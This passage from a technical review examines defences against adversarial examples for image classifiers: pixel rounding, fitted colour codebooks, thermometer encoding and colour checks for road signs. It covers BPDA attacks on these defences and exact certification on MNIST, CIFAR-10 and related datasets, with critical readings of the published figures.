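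Digits are less extreme than that. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) improved the training attack by letting it switch between limits. Each step tries one move per limit, brings each result back within its budget, and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With the same three budgets, the trained network was 58.4% accurate, compared with at most 42.1% for earlier methods in their tests. Those methods included the training strategies behind the 52.4% in the table, so differences in attacks or retraining must account for some of the gap. Even 58.4% is far below what adversarial training achieves against L∞ changes alone.

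### Changes that turn one digit into another

A classifier can also fail by giving the same answer when the correct answer has changed, as happens when rounding deletes a faint but visible stroke. At ε = 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke at brightness 0.4 and fade an existing one to 0.6. A person sees two strokes of nearly equal brightness, but rounding removes the new stroke and restores the old one, so the network receives the original digit.

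Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often people read a digit differently after it has been altered, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. The study extends a smaller first version in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for a similar picture of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It then altered the test digit to match that picture as closely as the limit on changes allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

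Forty people each labelled 100 pictures, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit. The unaltered digits were easy to label, since everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| L∞ budget | New digit, automatic changes | New digit, changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

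An automatic L0 method succeeded on 55% of digits, changing an average of 25.9 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues then gave the successful L∞ pictures to several classifiers and recorded how often each predicted the digit that people now saw.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3, original labels | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 33% | 51% |
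| ABS | 8% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% |

At a budget of 0.3, the labels from the two classifiers with the best L∞ scores never matched people's labels. These percentages are based on few pictures, since only 21 automatic changes at that budget met the 70% rule, but the first three classifiers rank in the same order at 0.4. The adversarially trained network was not meant to resist a budget as large as 0.4.

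A certificate does not protect against these attacks. In 2019, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published a network with a proof that at least 87% of test digits keep their correct label under any change of up to 0.4. On all 100 automatically altered pictures at 0.4, successful or not, this network gave the original label 96% of the time and the label people chose 63% of the time. On the 50 pictures altered by hand, it gave the label people chose 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right after the change.

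### What a score at ε = 0.3 measures

A classifier that agreed with people on every picture would have a robust accuracy of at most about 79% at ε = 0.3, because the automatic method turned 21% of the digits into a different digit. The classifier would report the new digit, and the benchmark would count an error. The changes made by hand put the limit at 74%. Both estimates come from small samples, and more skilful editing would lower them. The 89.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported is well above both, so part of that score very probably comes from ignoring changes that people can see. Above roughly 80%, a higher score at ε = 0.3 is poor evidence that a classifier recognises digits better.

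Training with a smaller budget doesn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people fell as the budget rose. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on label-changing pictures at 0.3 and above. For a given digit, the natural limit on robustness is the smallest change that makes people read a different digit. A classifier that is robust only below that limit can still fail on larger changes that leave the digit the same, and one that is robust above it must miss some changes that alter the digit. A distance measure that always separated these two kinds of change would give a perfect classifier, because each new picture could be labelled by comparing it with one example of every digit.

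The problem is hard to see on MNIST because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so crude cues work better than they should. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the digit 8 fairly well, and changing pixel values by 0.4 hardly affects this cue. Relying on such cues doesn't lower a network's ordinary test accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues added random rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed less often than an ordinary network did.

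### Training against both errors

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, added label-changing pictures to the training set. They generated 500 with the automatic method and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 PGD pictures at ε = 0.3 and on 100 label-changing pictures that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

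| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on label-changing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing pictures | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind of picture after the other removed much of the resistance to PGD. Training on both at once lowered accuracy under PGD by about ten points and raised accuracy on label-changing pictures by 13 points. The labels had to come from people, because when Rauter and colleagues instead gave each picture the label of the program's starting picture, an ordinary network's natural accuracy fell to 7.9%.

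The compromise seems real, but the figures are rough. Accuracy swung widely during training, and at one point the combined network reached 87% and 76%. The 99.9% natural accuracy is also surprisingly high for this design, since the naturally trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 99.17%. Rauter and colleagues didn't test binarised inputs. If rounding makes two pictures identical, no retraining could teach a network to tell them apart.

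## Rounding the pixels of colour photographs

Rounding protects digits because most of their pixels start near black or white, too far from the cutoff for an attacker with a budget of 0.3 to push them across it. Colour photographs contain every shade in between, so some of their pixels start close to the cutoff.

Suppose the red, green and blue values of a picture are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each by at most ε = 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Rounding to k levels creates k − 1 cutoffs. The attacker can push any value within ε of a cutoff across it, so each cutoff exposes a band 2ε wide, about 6% of the range. A value that crosses a cutoff changes by a whole step, 1/(k − 1).

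| Levels per channel | Values the attacker can flip | Size of each flip | Flip as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 1.00 | 32 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.14 | 4.6 |
| 16 | 94% | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.03 | 1.0 |

With pixels rounded to two levels, the attacker can change only about 190 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, but can switch each of those fully on or off. Rounding therefore removes most of the attacker's changes and greatly enlarges the rest.

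In one simple case the two effects cancel. Take a classifier that multiplies each value by a weight w and adds up the results. Without rounding, the attacker can shift each term by |w|ε. With rounding, the attacker can flip a value with probability 2ε(k − 1), and the flip has size 1/(k − 1). Only half of the possible flips help, because a value just below a cutoff can only go up and a value just above it can only go down. The expected shift per term is

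½ · 2ε(k − 1) · |w| / (k − 1) = |w|ε

which is what the attacker had without rounding, for any number of levels up to 16. Real networks are not linear and real photographs do not use all shades equally, so rounding can do somewhat better or worse than this.

### Attackers who do not know about the rounding

Early results on colour pictures were mixed, even under conditions that favoured the defence. Xu and colleagues rounded each channel to 4 bits, or 16 levels, because they could see a loss of quality below that. As in their main MNIST tests, they attacked the network without the rounding step.

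| Attack | CIFAR-10, no rounding | CIFAR-10, 16 levels | ImageNet, no rounding | ImageNet, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (natural accuracy) | 94.84% | 93.11% | 69.70% | 68.00% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 15% | 21% | 1% | 5% |
| Basic iterative method | 8% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L∞ | 0% | 69% | 0% | 66% |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 0% | 84% | 10% | 84% |

As on MNIST, rounding often undid the small changes that the Carlini–Wagner attacks make. The basic iterative method does not minimise its changes, and it defeated rounding on most pictures even though it was not adapted to it. Its largest pixel change was only about 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on ImageNet. On MNIST, rounding kept accuracy at 87% against the same method with changes of 0.3.

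Xu and colleagues judged these results too weak for rounding to serve as a defence on its own, even against attackers who didn't know about it. Rounding also contributed less to their detector on colour pictures. At its best setting for CIFAR-10, rounding alone detected 44.6% of successful adversarial examples, compared with 90.3% for one-bit rounding alone on MNIST. A light blur detected 83.6% on CIFAR-10.

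He et al. then ran their adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 pictures with 3 bits per channel and found that small changes still fooled the network. Without rounding, the changes that fooled a network were already much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, with an average L2 length of 0.214 compared with 1.38.

### Fixed levels on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues ran the most complete set of tests with BPDA. On CIFAR-10, they attacked the naturally and adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had published. Each attack took 40 steps, with a budget of 2/255 for the naturally trained network and 8/255 for the adversarially trained one. Each cell below gives natural accuracy, then robust accuracy. "Retrained" means that Chen and colleagues continued the same kind of training on rounded images.

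| Levels per channel | Naturally trained, 2/255 | Same, retrained | Adversarially trained, 8/255 | Same, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 95.01% / 4.20% | – | 87.25% / 45.50% | – |
| 32 | 94.40% / 4.51% | 94.81% / 6.10% | 87.20% / 47.20% | 87.60% / 47.13% |
| 16 | 92.71% / 6.72% | 94.22% / 13.84% | 87.09% / 47.11% | 87.65% / 47.18% |
| 8 | 83.66% / 9.12% | 92.27% / 28.13% | 86.51% / 46.80% | 87.24% / 46.89% |
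| 2 | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% | 74.59% / 34.30% | 78.35% / 38.32% |

Rounding to two levels with retraining gives 46.44%, the best result for a naturally trained network and a large gain over 4.20%, but it lowers natural accuracy by almost 15 points. The attack budget is also only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, which favours coarse rounding. If the pixel values were evenly spread, an attacker could flip only 1.6% of them, about 48 numbers per picture. The 46.44% is therefore not comparable with the 45.50% that the adversarially trained network reached at 8/255 without rounding.

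The score may be too high even for 2/255. The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the rounded picture, but with two levels each flip changes a value by 1, so the gradient is a poor guide to which flips would help the attack. The smooth substitute that Chen and colleagues used for the rounding step doesn't solve this. When rounding acts on each channel separately, the substitute always slopes upwards, so PGD takes the same steps as it would if the attacker ignored the rounding. An attack that tests actual flips, without gradients, might lower the score considerably.

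The adversarially trained network gains at most 1.7 points, from 45.50% to 47.20%, with 32 levels. At two levels it loses 11 points, or seven with retraining. So naturally and adversarially trained networks respond to coarser rounding in opposite ways. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training moves pictures further from the boundary between classes. Small changes that remain after rounding then matter less, and extra levels mainly preserve useful detail. A naturally trained network can be fooled by almost any change that remains, so it benefits from coarser rounding, which removes more of them.

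They also found that adversarial retraining on discretised CIFAR-10 images did not generalise well. With a palette of 50 colours, robust accuracy approached 100% on the training images but never exceeded 50% on the test images.

All these networks date from 2018 or earlier. Better adversarial training has since raised the best robust accuracy at 8/255 to about 75%, against stronger attacks, so the 1.7-point gain from rounding is small by comparison.

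### Road signs, ImageNet and clothing

Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on GTSRB, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, using only two levels on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives natural and robust accuracy when pixels are rounded before they enter an existing network that has not been retrained.

| Network and budget | No rounding | 2 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, naturally trained, 8/255 | 97.35% / 7.83% | 61.91% / 32.12% | 95.06% / 18.28% | 97.15% / 13.88% |
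| GTSRB, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 94.11% / 74.34% | 68.43% / 55.55% | 93.08% / 74.46% | 93.85% / 75.66% |
| ImageNet, naturally trained, 1/255 | 94.50% / 27.50% | 50.80% / 24.40% | 88.10% / 30.80% | 92.80% / 30.60% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained, 4/255 | 96.40% / 5.20% | 56.20% / 11.90% | 94.00% / 12.90% | 96.10% / 11.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, naturally trained, 0.1 | 91.18% / 0% | 77.18% / 38.07% | – | – |
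| Fashion-MNIST, adversarially trained, 0.1 | 86.26% / 71.53% | 82.68% / 66.52% | – | – |

On road signs, rounding to eight levels more than doubles the naturally trained network's robust accuracy and lowers its natural accuracy by about two points, but the network still misclassifies more than four in five signs under attack. Retraining barely changes the robust accuracy (18.47%). With adversarial training, the best result is 76.65%, at 16 levels with retraining, 2.3 points higher than without rounding. Chen and colleagues had also removed the darkest pictures, those with an average brightness below 50 out of 255, because they are easier to attack, although a camera on a road would have to handle such pictures.

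The figures for the naturally trained ImageNet network provide very little evidence about rounding, because the attack was weak. It took a single step and left the undefended network with 27.50% accuracy. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an iterative attack with changes of the same size left a smaller ImageNet network with 0% accuracy. The difference of about three points between 27.50% and 30.80% could disappear under a stronger attack.

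For the adversarially trained ImageNet network, rounding to eight levels raises robust accuracy from 5.20% to 12.90%. This is the largest relative gain from rounding for any adversarially trained network in the table, although the network was hardly robust to start with. The comparison may also favour rounding, since both versions were attacked with only ten steps. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, warn that it often needs more steps than an ordinary gradient attack because each step is only approximately right. They used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their own tests. Larger-scale adversarial training has since raised robust accuracy at this budget to 71.0%.

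On ImageNet, Athalye and colleagues also used the simplest form of BPDA to bypass bit-depth reduction, one of several input transformations that Guo and colleagues had tested as defences. They used similar methods against the strongest transformation in the set and made the classifier assign every picture a wrong class of their choosing, with a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per value.

Fashion-MNIST separates the effect of colour from that of intermediate shades. Its pictures are greyscale like the digits, but rounding them to black and white raises robust accuracy only to 38.07%, or 41.41% with retraining. On MNIST it reached 75.39% and 80.91%, even with a perturbation budget three times as large. Rounding also lowers natural accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 14 points before retraining, because some of the detail that distinguishes garments is in the greys. Rounding in front of the adversarially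 trained network lowers robust accuracy from 71.53% to 66.52%, and retraining brings it back only to 69.99%.

### Codebooks fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels do not depend on the colours in the pictures. Chen and colleagues illustrate the drawback with single-pixel pictures, in which one class has values near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to black or white turns both classes white. A codebook with the values 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes apart and still remove small changes.

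They tried two ways of finding such codebooks. Both work on whole colours, so each codeword is a triple of red, green and blue.

- Density estimation counts how often each exact colour occurs in the training set and takes the most common one as a codeword. It then discards all pixels within a distance r of that colour and repeats the process on the remaining pixels until it has k codewords.
- The k-medoids method starts with k random pixels as codewords and adds up the distance from every training pixel to its nearest codeword. It then swaps codewords for other pixels whenever that lowers the total.

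Rounding each channel to eight levels gives 512 colours, so it is not directly comparable with a fitted palette of eight colours. The table therefore compares palettes of similar size on CIFAR-10, for the naturally trained network after retraining, at 2/255.

| Codebook | Colours | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | 2 | 68.50% | 46.70% |
| Two levels per channel | 8 | 80.38% | 46.44% |
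| Density estimation | 10 | 81.60% | 43.40% |
| k-medoids | 300 | 93.91% | 17.08% |
| Density estimation | 500 | 93.53% | 19.81% |
| Eight levels per channel | 512 | 92.27% | 28.13% |

The fitted palettes give slightly higher natural accuracy and lower robust accuracy than evenly spaced ones of about the same size, so they move along the same trade-off instead of improving it. The adversarially trained network did no better with fitted colours than with evenly spaced levels, reaching 47.11% at 8/255.

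The results on the other photographs are a little more favourable. With a palette of 50 fitted colours, the naturally trained road-sign network has 90.01% natural and 26.42% robust accuracy at 8/255. Compared with eight levels per channel, robust accuracy is eight points higher and natural accuracy five points lower. With adversarial training, the best fitted palette reaches 76.66%, almost the same as 16 plain levels. On ImageNet, 500 fitted colours raise the adversarially trained network to 16.00% at 4/255, about three points above the best plain setting, again under only ten attack steps.

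The choice of method mattered much only on Fashion-MNIST. Before retraining, density estimation gave the same scores as plain rounding, probably because it picked black and white, the most common values. The k-medoids codewords raised the naturally trained network's score to 48.44%, ten points more than plain rounding, and to 51.53% with retraining. Plain rounding had made the adversarially trained network worse, but the k-medoids codewords raised its score from 71.53% to 73.63%. With two codewords, the cutoff lies halfway between them, so codewords other than black and white can move it to a brightness that fewer pixels share. This would account for the gain, though Chen and colleagues don't analyse it in detail.

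Colour photographs have no such gap. The CIFAR-10 training set contains about 4 million distinct colours, and when Chen and colleagues plotted samples of them by red, green and blue value, they found no separate clusters. The densest region was the line of greys from black to white. Density estimation picks its codewords along that line, so they represent strong colours badly and many pixels lie near the boundaries between them.

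For the palettes of 100 or more colours, Chen and colleagues set the distance r to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. If two codewords are just over 16 apart, the boundary between them is about 8 from each, so an attacker with a budget of 8 can reach it even from a pixel that matches a codeword exactly. Increasing r to 64 protects pixels close to a codeword, but the CIFAR-10 palettes with that spacing had at most ten colours, and natural accuracy was below 82% even after retraining.

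### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) kept discrete pixel values but changed how the network receives them. The encoding replaces each value x with a row of l bits. Bit k is 1 if x is greater than k/l and 0 otherwise, so with ten levels the value 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row of ones grows with brightness, like the column in a thermometer.

This encoding carries no more information than rounding to ten levels, but the network's first layer has a separate weight for each bit, so it can respond to brightness in steps of any size rather than in proportion to it. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that adversarial examples exist because networks behave largely linearly, and the encoding is meant to break that linearity.

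An ordinary gradient attack can't work on bits, so Buckman and colleagues devised their own attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used seven steps of it for adversarial training. They claimed to have raised the best accuracy under the strongest known attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10, and from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST. They also reported gains on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

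The encoding doesn't remove the attacker's opportunities. With ten levels, nine cutoffs lie inside the range, so at 8/255 an attacker could push about 56% of evenly spread values across one, and each crossing switches a bit fully on or off. Athalye and colleagues searched for those crossings with BPDA. Their smooth substitute for each bit was the ramp

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

which is zero up to the cutoff and rises steadily above it. They tried the ramp on both passes too, but that attack was many times less effective, because it no longer faced the actual defence.

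| CIFAR-10 network | Budget | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under the attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding only | 0.015 | – | 1% |
| Encoding only | 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| Encoding with adversarial training | 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training without encoding | 0.031 | – | 47% |

Without adversarial training, the encoding gave no measurable protection. With adversarial training, the network was 17 points less robust than one that received ordinary pixels. Athalye and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the attack used in training. The network had learned to withstand LS-PGA, a comparatively weak attack, and so never adapted to stronger ones. A better training attack would probably have closed most of the gap, but not made the network much more robust than the one that received ordinary pixels. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained their network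 on CIFAR-10 images with 8 to 32 levels, it also ended at about 47%.

In the original evaluation, adversarial examples made for a different, adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while LS-PGA, with full access to the encoded network, left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more could always use the other attacker's pictures and so should never do worse. When it happens, the stronger attacker's gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues list other symptoms, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, or an attack that still fails on some pictures when there is no limit on how much it can change them. They examined nine defences accepted at the same 2018 conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

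### A coarse colour feature for road signs

Rounding single pixels fails on photographs partly because a small change to a pixel can flip its rounded value, which the network then uses directly. Eykholt and colleagues tried using the dominant colour of a road sign, a much coarser feature that pools many pixels. An attacker limited to small changes can't easily make most of a red stop sign look blue.

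Their program first finds the sign from its colour contrast and blacks out the rest. It then labels each remaining pixel red, blue or yellow, whichever hue is nearest, and takes a vote in which clearer colours count for more. The winning colour determines which signs are allowed. Red allows "stop" and "do not enter" but not, for instance, "keep left". An ordinary classifier also identifies the sign, and if its answer isn't on the allowed list, the system rejects it and reports an inconsistency, but doesn't supply the correct answer.

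Eykholt and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of American and German signs, and it reached a natural accuracy of 97.51% on the GTSRB test set. They then altered 3,021 pictures of stop signs, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, so that the classifier would label each one as one of eight blue signs or as a yellow one.

| Target | Adversarial examples that fooled the classifier | Share for which the colour vote still gave red |
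|---|---|---|
| Blue signs | 13,633 | 93.53% |
| Yellow signs | 2,389 | 95.33% |

The attack targeted only the classifier, so these figures don't measure resistance to someone who also attacks the colour vote. As a partial check, Eykholt and colleagues shifted one or more whole colour channels up or down by 8/255. The colour vote stayed red under every shift for about 75% of the stop signs. An attacker who chose the changes pixel by pixel might do better, so 75% is an upper limit. The failures were mostly dark pictures, which tend towards blue, and blurred ones, in which the program misjudged where the sign was.

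Even a perfect colour vote would leave many attacks open. It can't prevent confusion between "stop" and "do not enter", or between "keep left" and "keep right", since both signs in each pair have the same colour. White signs leave a bigger gap. White has no hue, so Eykholt and colleagues suggest accepting a white sign's label whichever colour wins the vote. An attacker could then make the classifier label a stop sign as a white speed-limit sign without triggering the check. Only 11 of the 45 classes are red, blue or yellow, so if the other 34 all count as white, the colour vote rules out very few wrong answers.

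## Why the clustering of pixel values decides the outcome

Plain rounding, fitted palettes and thermometer encoding all reduce a pixel to one of a short list of values, called a codebook. Chen and colleagues explain that this works on some datasets and fails on others because the codebook must meet two requirements. The first is separability, which means that the values are too far apart for an attacker to move a pixel from one to another. The second is representativity, which means that some classifier can still be accurate on the rounded images.

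Keeping codewords far apart usually conflicts with preserving detail, because widely spaced codewords must be few, and rounding to a few values erases detail. Extra codewords restore the detail but also add boundaries for the attacker to push pixels across. The conflict disappears if a dataset's pixel values form tight groups with wide gaps between them, because the defender can then place one codeword in each group and every boundary in a gap. MNIST comes close to this, but CIFAR-10 has no such gaps, so the defender has to give up either accuracy or robustness.

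### An idealised image built from codewords

Chen and colleagues first defined an artificial kind of image on which rounding provably works. Each image starts as a skeleton, in which every pixel is exactly one of k true codewords. Random noise then shifts each pixel a little:

x[i] = u[i] + ζ[i]

The argument uses these symbols:

- x[i] is pixel i of the finished image, and u[i] is the same pixel of the skeleton.
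- ζ[i] is the noise, which is never larger than Γ/8 and is more often small than large.
- Γ is the smallest distance between any two true codewords.
- ν is the largest error in the defender's codebook, that is, the furthest any of its codewords lies from the true one it stands for.

All distances are L∞, so the distance between two colours is the largest difference in red, green or blue. The defender has to estimate the true codewords from training images. Density estimation suits this task because the most common colour in each group should be at or near the group's centre. The model also makes every codeword equally common on average, so that the training set contains enough pixels from each group. Chen and colleagues note that a weaker condition would be enough.

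Proposition 1 in their paper assumes that Γ is greater than 16ν and that the attacker's budget is at most 5ν. The proof adds up everything that can separate a pixel from the codeword it should be rounded to:

| Source of the distance | Largest share of Γ |
|---|---|
| Noise in the image | 2/16 |
| The attacker's change | just under 5/16 |
| Error in the defender's codeword | just under 1/16 |
| Total | just under 8/16 |

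The pixel is therefore less than half of Γ from the right codeword. By the same calculation, it is more than half of Γ from every other codeword, because the true codewords are at least Γ apart. Rounding picks the right codeword at every pixel, so the base network receives a picture that differs from the skeleton by at most ν. If the network correctly classifies every picture within ν of the skeleton, the defended network withstands every attack of up to 5ν. Chen and colleagues call this a fivefold boost in robustness.

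The factor of five comes only from how the proof divides the gap. If the defender knows the codewords exactly, the same reasoning allows the attacker 3/8 of Γ, and the network then receives the skeleton itself. Eykholt and colleagues similarly argued that snapping each input to the nearest point in a known set of clean inputs would remove adversarial examples completely and leave a task easy enough for a much simpler classifier.

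The proposition also requires more of the base network than it needs to. In the idealised model, the rounded picture is the same whatever the attacker does, so the attack never reaches the network. The network only has to recognise pictures whose colours are slightly wrong in the same way every time. Robust accuracy should then equal natural accuracy on rounded images. For the naturally trained MNIST network with rounding, natural accuracy was 98.76% and robust accuracy was 75.39%, so pixels that don't fit the model must account for at least 23 points of the loss.

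### How well digits and photographs fit the model

For MNIST, the true codewords are black and white, so Γ is 1. The proposition covers a budget of 0.3 if ν is 0.06, because 16 × 0.06 is 0.96. It also requires every pixel to lie within 0.125 of black or white. Chen and colleagues' histogram shows most pixels at black or close to white and very few in between. By the rough count used earlier, about 78 pixels in each digit are grey, and about 73 of those are more than 0.125 from both ends. Over 90% of the pixels fit the model, but the attacker uses the ones that don't.

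CIFAR-10 is much further from meeting the clustering condition. On the 0-to-255 scale, a budget of 8 requires ν to be at least 1.6, so the true codewords must be at least 26 levels apart and every pixel must be within 3 levels of one. At that spacing, the colour range has room for at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 codewords. Each can cover 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 colours, so together they can cover at most 343,000, but the CIFAR-10 training set contains about 4 million. Wider spacing would allow larger groups but fewer of them.

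A count of distinct colours gives rare ones as much weight as common ones, so Chen and colleagues also took a sample of colours and counted the training pixels within 8 levels of each in every channel. The largest count was 1,567,080, or about 3% of the 51.2 million pixels in the training set, and many colours had counts of only hundreds or a few thousand. In MNIST, by contrast, the group near black contains about 82% of all pixels.

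These measurements show that the two datasets differ in the way the theory requires, but they can't show that this difference is the cause, because digits and photographs differ in many other ways. Altering the pixel values within one dataset is a more direct test.

### Certifying a digit by listing its reachable images

The same reasoning gives a certificate for real images, with no assumption about how they arose. For each pixel, the defender lists the codewords it could round to after any change within the budget. Under a budget of 0.3, a black pixel has one possible codeword and a pixel at 0.6 has two. The combinations of one codeword per pixel are all the pictures that could reach the network. If three pixels have two codewords each and the rest have one, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such pictures. The defender runs the network on all of them, and if every answer is correct, no attack within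 the budget can succeed on that digit.

With two grey levels and an L∞ limit, the attacker can set each pixel independently, so every picture on the list is one that the attacker can really produce. A wrong answer therefore proves that the digit is vulnerable. The method is inconclusive only when the list is too long to check. Chen and colleagues applied it to the 10,000 MNIST test digits and gave up on any digit whose list exceeded a set length:

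| Budget | Longest list checked | Certified | Proved vulnerable or wrong | List too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2^30 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 2^30 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 2^26 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2^25 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2^25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2^25 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.10, the certificate gives robust accuracy almost exactly. The true figure lies between 96.43% and 97.73%, since only 1.30% of cases are undecided. Chen and colleagues compare their 96.43% with the best certified figure they knew of at that budget, 94.18%, which Kolter and Wong obtained with a much more complicated method. The base network was probably the adversarially trained one, because its accuracy with this codebook was 98.17% without an attack, which matches the certificate's 98.1% at a budget of zero. The naturally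 trained network scored 98.81%.

The drop from 96.43% to 4.31% greatly exaggerates the attacker's gain. The share of digits proved vulnerable also falls as the budget grows, from 2.27% to 0.02%, even though a digit that fails at 0.10 can't become safe at 0.30. Those digits have moved into the last column, along with many that may be safe. Chen and colleagues also limited their checks to shorter lists at the larger budgets, which made the drop steeper. More than 99% of the few digits with short enough lists at 0.30 passed, but these digits have unusually little grey, so their results are weak evidence about the others.

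The certificate therefore doesn't contradict the 97.24% that the adversarially trained network scored under attack at 0.30 with this codebook. The true figure could be anywhere between 4.31% and 97.24%. But if the certificate describes the same network, there is another reason to suspect that the attack missed adversarial examples. The failures at 0.10 already cap robust accuracy at 97.73%, so a true figure of 97.24% at 0.30 would mean that tripling the budget lowered accuracy by at most 0.49 percentage points.

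Chen and colleagues also estimated how far the results would hold for digits outside the test set. They used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, and reported a lower bound of 94.97% on the certified share at a budget of 0.10, with 99% confidence. For 10,000 digits, the inequality gives a deduction of about 1.5 percentage points, but their formula deducts 1.5% of the certified share. The difference is negligible at a budget of 0.10. At 0.30, the lower bound should be about 2.8%, not the 4.24% they report.

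### A solver that does not list images one by one

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) avoids the long lists by changing the network. In a binarised neural network, the weights and internal signals have only two possible values, apart from weights that training removes. Each unit switches on when enough of its inputs are on. Jia and Rinard also rounded the input to levels 2ε apart. The search for an attack on such a network can be written as a logical formula that is satisfiable exactly when an adversarial example exists. A solver can then rule out huge numbers of reachable images in one step.

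At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, their larger network had no timeouts, and each case took an average of 0.12 seconds to set up and solve. The network classified 77.59% of digits correctly under every possible attack, far above the 4.31% that listing could establish. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result confirms that a high share of undecided cases reflects the checking method and doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is vulnerable. The solver was this fast because the network had been trained to suit it, with a penalty that kept the switching thresholds low. Without that penalty, the solver took an average of 41 minutes per digit on a similar network, measured on a sample of 40 digits.

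Exact verification also shows how much a gradient attack can miss. PGD left the network with 87.90% accuracy, ten points above the true figure. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Jia and Rinard trained a version with a common substitute for the gradient of a step. It scored 22.79% under PGD but 11.13% under exact verification. Better substitutes and extra training examples from the solver narrowed the gap, to 26.41% and 22.55%. Chen and colleagues also used smooth substitutes for steps in their tests, so their results could contain errors of this size.

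### Counting the reachable images

Chen and colleagues used the number of reachable images to measure how hard a dataset is to defend. If |Cᵢ| is the number of codewords that pixel i can reach, the total is the product of |Cᵢ| over all d pixels. These products are enormous, so they report

(1/d) · log_k(|C₁| · |C₂| · … · |C_d|)

where k is the size of the codebook. The result is 0 if the attacker can't change any pixel's codeword and 1 if every pixel can reach every codeword.

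The median MNIST digit has a score of about 0.06. With d = 784 and k = 2, the base-2 logarithm of the product is 784 × 0.06, or about 47, so the attacker can flip 47 pixels and reach 2^47 images, roughly 140 trillion. Checking them all for a single digit would take more than four years at a million images per second. The paper correctly states that 47 of the 784 pixels can change, but it gives the product itself as 47, which contradicts its own formula.

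Chen and colleagues don't state the budget used for the median of 47, but their certificate results narrow it down. At a budget of 0.15, only 29% of digits had more than 26 pixels that could flip, so the median was at most 26. At 0.20, 74% had more than 25. A median of 47 therefore requires a budget well above 0.15, most likely 0.3, their standard setting for attacks on MNIST. If so, the earlier estimate of 59 exposed pixels was somewhat too high.

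For CIFAR-10 with 300 codewords, the median score is about 0.27. Each picture has 1,024 pixels, and 1,024 × 0.27 is about 276, so the attacker can reach about 300^276 images, a number with 684 digits. That is an average of 4.7 codewords per pixel, compared with 1.04 on MNIST. The budget is again unstated, but 8/255 fits better than 2/255, because the 300 colours that density estimation chose are more than 16 levels apart, and a change of 2 levels would rarely bring so many within reach.

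The number of images an attacker can reach doesn't alone predict whether a defence works. Without rounding, a CIFAR-10 attacker with a budget of 8 can change each of an image's 3,072 numbers to up to 17 values, counting the original, and so reach up to 17^3072 images, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Rounding to 300 colours removes nearly all of these images, but it raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

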